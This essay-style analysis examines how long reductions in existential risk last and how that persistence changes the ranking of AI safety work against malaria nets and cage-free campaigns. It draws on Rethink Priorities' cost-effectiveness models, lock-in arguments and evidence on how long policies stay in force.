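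Schwitzgebel uses the example to show that such stories are easy to tell and that we have no good way of choosing between them, not to recommend extinction. Still, this story depends on humanity being almost certain to die out within the billion years. With the same numbers, even a 0.5% chance of surviving the whole period would make carrying on the better option, unless a gentler species would have evolved in our absence. Schwitzgebel also concedes that obliterating the Earth would probably make the billion-year future much worse. It is hard to accept this and also hold that making such an event slightly less likely has no expected value that far ahead.

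If there is even a small chance that every action has infinitely many good and bad effects, expected values become undefined. A funder then couldn't use them to compare malaria nets with existential-risk work, or even with arson, so the problem gives no reason to prefer one cause over another.

### Whether preventing extinction fades like other effects

Vasco Grilo argues on the Effective Altruism Forum from evidence that the measurable effects of health and development projects seem to fade to nothing within decades or at most centuries. Grilo expects the same of efforts to prevent extinction, which would mostly shift probability from the worst futures to ones that are only slightly better. The easiest way to avoid extinction in 2025 may be to postpone it to 2026. In that case, a large reduction in the 2025 risk would add almost nothing to the chance of an enormous future, even if such a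 future is likely.

A reader replied that lowering this year's risk also improves the odds of reaching every later year, unless the risk in some later year rises to offset it. In Muñoz Morán's example, halving the risk for five years raises the chance of surviving them by 0.56% in relative terms. The risk in the sixth year would have to jump from 0.22% to 0.78% to cancel that gain. Grilo accepted this implication of the argument but denied expecting people to get worse at preventing extinction, arguing that it is harder to shift probability to a much more valuable future than to a slightly better one.

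The reader's objection seems right in most cases. An action's influence on the risk in later years should fade, but it can fade completely without undoing survival. Health projects are also weak evidence here, because their beneficiaries eventually die and the people who went without often catch up, so in Tarsney's terms neither the better nor the worse state is persistent. Grilo's argument applies where an action only postpones a danger. If a moratorium delays a dangerous experiment by a year and the same laboratory then runs it under the same conditions, the risk in the later year rises.

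Extinction may also be less final than the reply assumes. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates a better than 50% chance that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, it gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos. If these replacements were as good as humanity, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than if nothing replaced us. It also argues that some political and technological changes, including institutions enforced by advanced AI, could last as long as extinction.

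The timing of a replacement matters as much as its probability. A 50% chance that a new civilisation appears on Earth within 500 million years is equivalent to about 1.4 positive events per billion years. Adding that rate to a q of one in 100,000 has almost no effect, because other events would almost always have cancelled the difference long before a new civilisation appeared. Replacement removes most of the value only if human civilisation would otherwise have lasted for hundreds of millions of years.

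### What a low later risk requires

The gain from preventing extinction lasts if later extinction risk is low. In *Charting the precipice*, a report for Rethink Priorities, David Rhys Bernard examines the most popular reason to expect low later risk, which is that AI with the right goals will end the time of perils. He divides the case for giving existential-risk work overwhelming priority into 18 premises about present risk, later risk, the value of the future and ethics.

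Five of the conditions concern later risk. The AI must be capable enough to solve the other existential risks, including natural ones such as supervolcanoes and political ones such as war between great powers. It must prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI afterwards. Its goals must stay right indefinitely, through every successor and every attempt to corrupt it. A malicious group must never gain control of it. And there must be no unknown danger that destroys civilisation before anyone has a plan for it. Some of these conditions may conflict with other things people want. For example, if biological weapons become easier to make than to defend against, safety might require more surveillance than people will tolerate.

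Bernard thinks it reasonable to give the whole case a low probability. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, a 50% chance for each would give the conclusion a probability of 0.00038%, and 75% for each would give 0.56%. Bernard offers these figures only as illustrations, since some premises may be unnecessary and several are probably correlated. The 18 premises also cover more than how long survival lasts. For the five about later risk alone, the same calculation gives 3% and 24%. Those figures would be higher if the five premises were correlated, or if there were other routes to safety, such as settling space without the help of AI.

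How low the risk must fall depends on whether survivors settle space. With Tarsney's cautious value for p, nullifying events can occur at a rate of up to 1.3% per century and the grant is still justified if civilisation spreads through the galaxy. If it stays on Earth, the rate can be no higher than about one in 800,000 per century. Bernard notes that people might agree to have an AI protect them from extinction and still disagree about whether to settle space.

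## How persistence changes the ranking of AI safety work

A funder needs a common unit to compare AI safety with malaria nets or farm animal welfare. Rethink Priorities' cross-cause cost-effectiveness model (CCM), released in November 2023, uses the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to death or illness. Users enter their assumptions about a project, and the model estimates how many DALYs the project averts per $1,000.

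### How the CCM values an AI project

The CCM runs 150,000 simulations of each project. Each simulation draws a value for every uncertain quantity from a range that the user can change, then randomly determines whether the project works, does nothing or backfires. The project scores zero if humanity would have survived anyway or dies out despite it. If the project prevents extinction, it scores all the years of human life that follow, up to a cutoff date. If it causes extinction, the years lost are subtracted from its score.

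One of the ready-made examples is a "megaproject" against misaligned AI that costs at least $8 billion. By default, it has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk and a 30% chance that it raises it, so the overall chances of success and backfire are 1.9% and 0.8%. A backfire does 30% as much harm as a success does good, so on average the project is worth 1.6% of a success. In one user's early run with the default settings, more than 99.6% of the simulations showed no effect, because even a project that changes the risk rarely changes what happens. The average was still 154 DALYs per $1,000, compared with 21 for a charity that just meets the funding standard of the evaluator GiveWell and 719 for chicken welfare campaigns.

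The CCM accounts for both how long a project reduces risk and how long the outcome lasts. It assumes that a project changes the risk for a few decades, not permanently. One project's description gives the reduction it achieves "before it is rendered obsolete". How long the outcome lasts depends on the yearly extinction risk, which users can set separately for several future "risk eras", and on the cutoff year, 3023 by default. Users who choose a later cutoff can also set how fast humanity settles space and how many people live around each star.

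The announcement describes no setting for how long an existential-risk project keeps the risk down. Users enter the total reduction, so someone comparing a five-year law with a fifty-year law must first work out how the difference in duration affects that total. Animal welfare projects do have a duration setting. A member of the team thought of it as the time until companies would have adopted the same policy anyway (contingency), but said users could also treat it as the time until companies break their promises.

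Few people liked the default cutoff of a thousand years. One reader thought it was far too short for people who care about the distant future and several times too long for everyone else. The team had been divided and called it a compromise. But a later cutoff makes the results unstable. If a project has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing extinction, as another reader guessed, only one or two of the 150,000 simulations matter, and the average depends on whether those few were successes or backfires. Rethink Priorities found that with a long future, the average swung between positive and negative from run to run and stabilized only after billions of simulations.

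A third reader noticed that a project against natural disasters scored about as well as the AI projects, although natural disasters seem much less likely to cause extinction. The team replied that much of the natural-disaster project's value came from preventing smaller disasters, which doesn't depend on how long humanity survives. The team also advised putting "very little trust" in the default settings for projects, because it had struggled to agree on them. The 154 DALYs are therefore an example of how the CCM works rather than Rethink Priorities' estimate of what AI safety is worth.

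### The 2026 version

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations among causes using a newer model. The model combines 14 "worldviews", each a set of moral and factual assumptions. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* gives every worldview a wash-out factor between 0 and 1 for each of six periods, from the first five years to everything after 500 years. The factor allows for effects that fade and for a future smaller than the model assumes. A separate factor allows for the possibility that we cannot tell whether the effects are good or bad.

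For existential-risk work, whether the wash-out factor leaves far-future benefits any weight matters much more than how much weight it leaves them. In a worked example with data from March 2026, Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives effects after 500 years a weight of 0.1. The AI fund then scores 1.1 × 10³⁰, compared with about 20,000 for GiveWell's fund. The biosecurity and nuclear funds each score about ten times as much as the AI fund. The weight would have to fall to about 2 in 10²⁷ to bring the AI fund's far-future benefits down to GiveWell's level. Someone who is 99.99% sure that the benefits wash out would therefore still rank the AI fund far ahead, but someone who gives the distant future no weight might not. Five of the model's 14 worldviews, which together carry 30% of the total credence, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away.

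A donor's attitude to risk can reverse the result. If the donor mostly ignores the best 2.5% of possible outcomes, the AI fund's score falls to −2.7 × 10³¹, because most of the expected benefit was in those outcomes, while the outcomes where the fund backfires still count. For such a donor, a more durable future makes the fund look worse, because its effect on the chance of survival matters for longer.

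The inputs that a worldview sets do not include how long a fund's work keeps the risk down. In the launch discussion, the team said that the model mostly assumes a time of perils, in which even temporary reductions in risk matter, and named other patterns of risk as an area for improvement.

### If only the next few generations count

Laura Duffy's 2023 comparison for Rethink Priorities counts human lives only over the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until the deaths of our grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren. Duffy examined whether existential-risk work still beats the alternatives over that period, using twelve scenarios for spending $100 million with different chances of success and backfire and different amounts of risk removed.

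In Duffy's results, each basis point of existential risk removed per billion dollars averts about 118 DALYs per $1,000. This is close to the result of multiplying 0.01% by eight billion people and 150 years, then dividing by the money spent. Malaria nets avert about 19 DALYs per $1,000, so existential-risk work is as cost-effective as nets at about 0.16 basis points per billion dollars. Duffy emphasises a threshold of 1.5 basis points, where it becomes about ten times as cost-effective. Duffy treats smaller differences as too uncertain to decide between causes.

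Campaigns to free hens from cages are much harder to beat. Their value depends on how intense a hen's experiences can be relative to a human's. Estimates of this ratio based on Rethink Priorities' own research average 0.29 if hens are conscious. With those estimates, the campaigns avert 1,132 DALYs per $1,000, more than existential-risk work does in any scenario that Duffy considers plausible. With much lower estimates of 0.01 to 0.04, they avert 73 DALYs per $1,000.

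Duffy applies each reduction to the total risk over the whole period and lists timing and persistence among the omissions. Both are easy to add. Suppose AI causes a 0.2% risk of extinction every year, and $1 billion spent on a safety standard removes 0.25% of that risk while the standard is in force. The standard then removes 0.05 basis points of risk a year. The next table shows how long it must last to match each alternative, ignoring the small chance that humanity dies out in the meantime.

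| Alternative | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Basis points per $1 billion needed to match | Years the standard must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 19 | 0.16 | 3 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low value for hens | 73 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Ten times as good as malaria nets | 191 | about 1.5 | 30 |
| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' value for hens | 1,132 | 9.6 | 190 |

A standard that politicians repeal after two years does less good than malaria nets, and one that lasts thirty years does about ten times as much. Matching the cage-free campaigns at the higher value would take 190 years, which is longer than the whole period that Duffy counts. (The later years in the table are slightly too generous. A catastrophe in year 30 would destroy only 120 of the next 150 years, and allowing for this raises the thirty years to about 34.)

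A lasting outcome can make up for an intervention's short duration. If we count a thousand years instead of about 150, as the CCM does by default, and extinction risk is low after the first few decades, then each basis point is worth up to 6.7 times as much. The standard would then need to last about 29 years, instead of 190, to match the cage-free campaigns. Much longer futures, like those in Tarsney's cubic-growth model, would reduce this to days or less.

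Hayley Clatterbuck, a philosopher who worked on the same research, presented these results in a conference talk, *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). Clatterbuck called persistence an extremely strong driver of expected value, though with diminishing returns. According to Clatterbuck, researchers typically estimate that effective projects remove between 0.1 and 10 basis points of risk per billion dollars. If a billion dollars removed 0.05 basis points a year, an effect lasting two years would fall at the bottom of that range and one lasting 200 years at the top, so differences in duration alone could account for the whole range.

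A project's expected reduction in risk depends on more than how long its effect lasts. Two of Duffy's scenarios differ only in the chance that a project that has an effect lowers the risk instead of raising it. Increasing that chance from 55% to 90% doubles the expected reduction, from 0.8 to 1.6 basis points per billion, which is as good as making the standard last twice as long. If a project is more likely to do harm than good, a longer duration prolongs the harm.

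### If AI risk is concentrated in the next decade

The thirty-year threshold assumes that the danger from AI is the same every year. Many people who work on AI safety expect the outcome to depend on what happens within a few years, when companies first build systems that people cannot control. After that, they expect that either the problem will be solved or everyone will be dead. The next table shows how many basis points of risk the same billion dollars removes if the risk continues indefinitely, and if it disappears after ten years.

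| Years the standard lasts | 0.2% a year, indefinitely | 0.2% a year for ten years, then none | 0.6% a year for ten years, then none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the risk disappears after ten years, making the standard last longer than that adds nothing, so at a yearly risk of 0.2% the standard never reaches the threshold of 1.5 basis points, however long it lasts. The last column fits thirty years of the original risk into ten years. In that case, the standard reaches the threshold in year ten and gains nothing afterward.

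Clatterbuck's conclusion therefore holds only while there is risk left to remove. Fifty years of protection are worth ten times as much as five in Muñoz Morán's century-long time of perils, but only twice as much in a ten-year one. In the shorter period, when protection begins matters more than how long it lasts. A standard that takes five years to negotiate and then lasts for fifty misses the first half of the ten years, so a weaker one that starts immediately and lasts for ten might well be better. The CCM's lack of a duration setting also matters little to someone who expects such a short period, since "a few decades" covers all the dangerous years.

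### Whether aligned AI would lower the risk permanently

A reader of the CCM's announcement objected that some projects could reduce risk for far longer than a few decades. One example was building an aligned superintelligence, an AI that is much more capable than any human and pursues the goals its makers intended. The Rethink Priorities team replied that anyone who expects such an AI within a century can set the risk very low after that and treat the project as a small boost to the AI's eventual discovery. The team added that aligned superintelligence and extinction might not be inevitable, and that the CCM leaves out lasting changes to civilisation's course, which could be hugely important but are hard to model.

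The first part of the reply seems right if aligned superintelligence would arrive anyway. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.2% until it arrives and almost nothing afterwards. A project that brings it forward by a year removes one year of that risk, about 0.2 percentage points. The permanent fall in risk would have happened without the project, so it should not be counted as an effect of the project.

The reply is weaker if civilisation might otherwise never become safe. At a constant risk of 0.2% a year, humanity can expect about 500 more years. If a project makes permanent safety slightly more likely, its expected value includes a share of the difference between those 500 years and a future that might last for millions. The CCM cannot represent this, because its projects never change the risk in later eras.

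The case for such permanent changes rests on arguments about lock-in, which means fixing a feature of the world so firmly that later generations cannot change it. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue that human institutions drift because their members die, change their minds or get overthrown, and that AI could remove each of these causes. An institution could store its goals digitally, with enough backup copies and error correction to prevent loss. It could put AI systems with those goals in charge and regularly compare them with stored originals to catch any drift. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

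This argument is about what would be technically possible, and it assumes that people can build AI systems that reliably pursue the chosen goals. It applies to any goals, so a dictator could use the same methods as a government that wanted to prevent extinction. Lock-in therefore makes failures last as long as successes.

William MacAskill goes further in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, arguing that lasting effects of this kind are reasonably likely this century. Besides institutions enforced by AI, he points to rulers who need not die, people designing new beings with chosen preferences, and the settlement of space, where whoever arrives first may be able to hold a star system indefinitely. These mechanisms would make a state of the world durable, but only some would also keep extinction risk low. Bernard's five conditions for a safe AI-run world show how much else would be needed.

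In the discussion of the CCM, one reader guessed that a global dictatorship, if it arose, would have about a 5% chance of lasting more than ten billion years. Another put the chance at about one in a million. Neither estimate rests on data, and switching from one to the other would change the estimated value of any project whose main effect was to prevent permanent dictatorship by a factor of 50,000.

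### How long policies and promises last

The evidence about ordinary policies is better. In *Persistence in Policy*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that US states have put to close referendums since 1900. A policy that wins 51% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49%, so comparing narrow winners with narrow losers shows how passing a policy affects its chances of being in force later. Passing made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 and 100 years later. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence for acts of Congress and for referendums in other countries, and suggests that people mostly stop paying attention to an issue after the vote.

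This measures duration and contingency together, because it accounts for both winning policies that lawmakers later repeal and losing policies that they later adopt. It is also evidence against a steady rate of decay. If the advantage had fallen to 40 points after 20 years and kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have been 16 points after 40 years and one point after a century. Instead, many policies seem to lose their advantage early, and the rest keep it for a very long time.

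An advantage of 40 percentage points throughout a century amounts to an average of 40 extra years in force. In the example with a constant risk of 0.2% a year, 40 years of the safety standard would remove two basis points of risk, enough to pass Duffy's threshold. Forty years is also close to Muñoz Morán's suggested limit of fifty, but the average includes some policies that last for a century and others that hardly last at all.

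However, a law can stay in force after it has stopped working. Suppose a law requires safety tests for any AI system trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If better methods later allow companies to build equally dangerous systems with a tenth of the computing power, the law won't cover them. Technology changes much faster in AI than in most areas that states vote on, so the referendum results probably overstate how long AI laws will be useful.

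Some early AI policies did not stay in force. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months later. In September 2023, the AI company Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, after about two and a half years. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the organisers of a public statement against the company cited this decision. In the example with constant risk, a standard as short-lived as the executive order or the pause commitments would do less good than malaria nets.

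Two cases are too few to generalize from, and both involve unusually fragile kinds of policy. A new president can revoke an executive order alone, and a company can rewrite its own promises, whereas repealing a law takes a majority in the legislature. Some effects can also outlive the policy. The US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up shortly after Biden's order, continued under a new name after the revocation.
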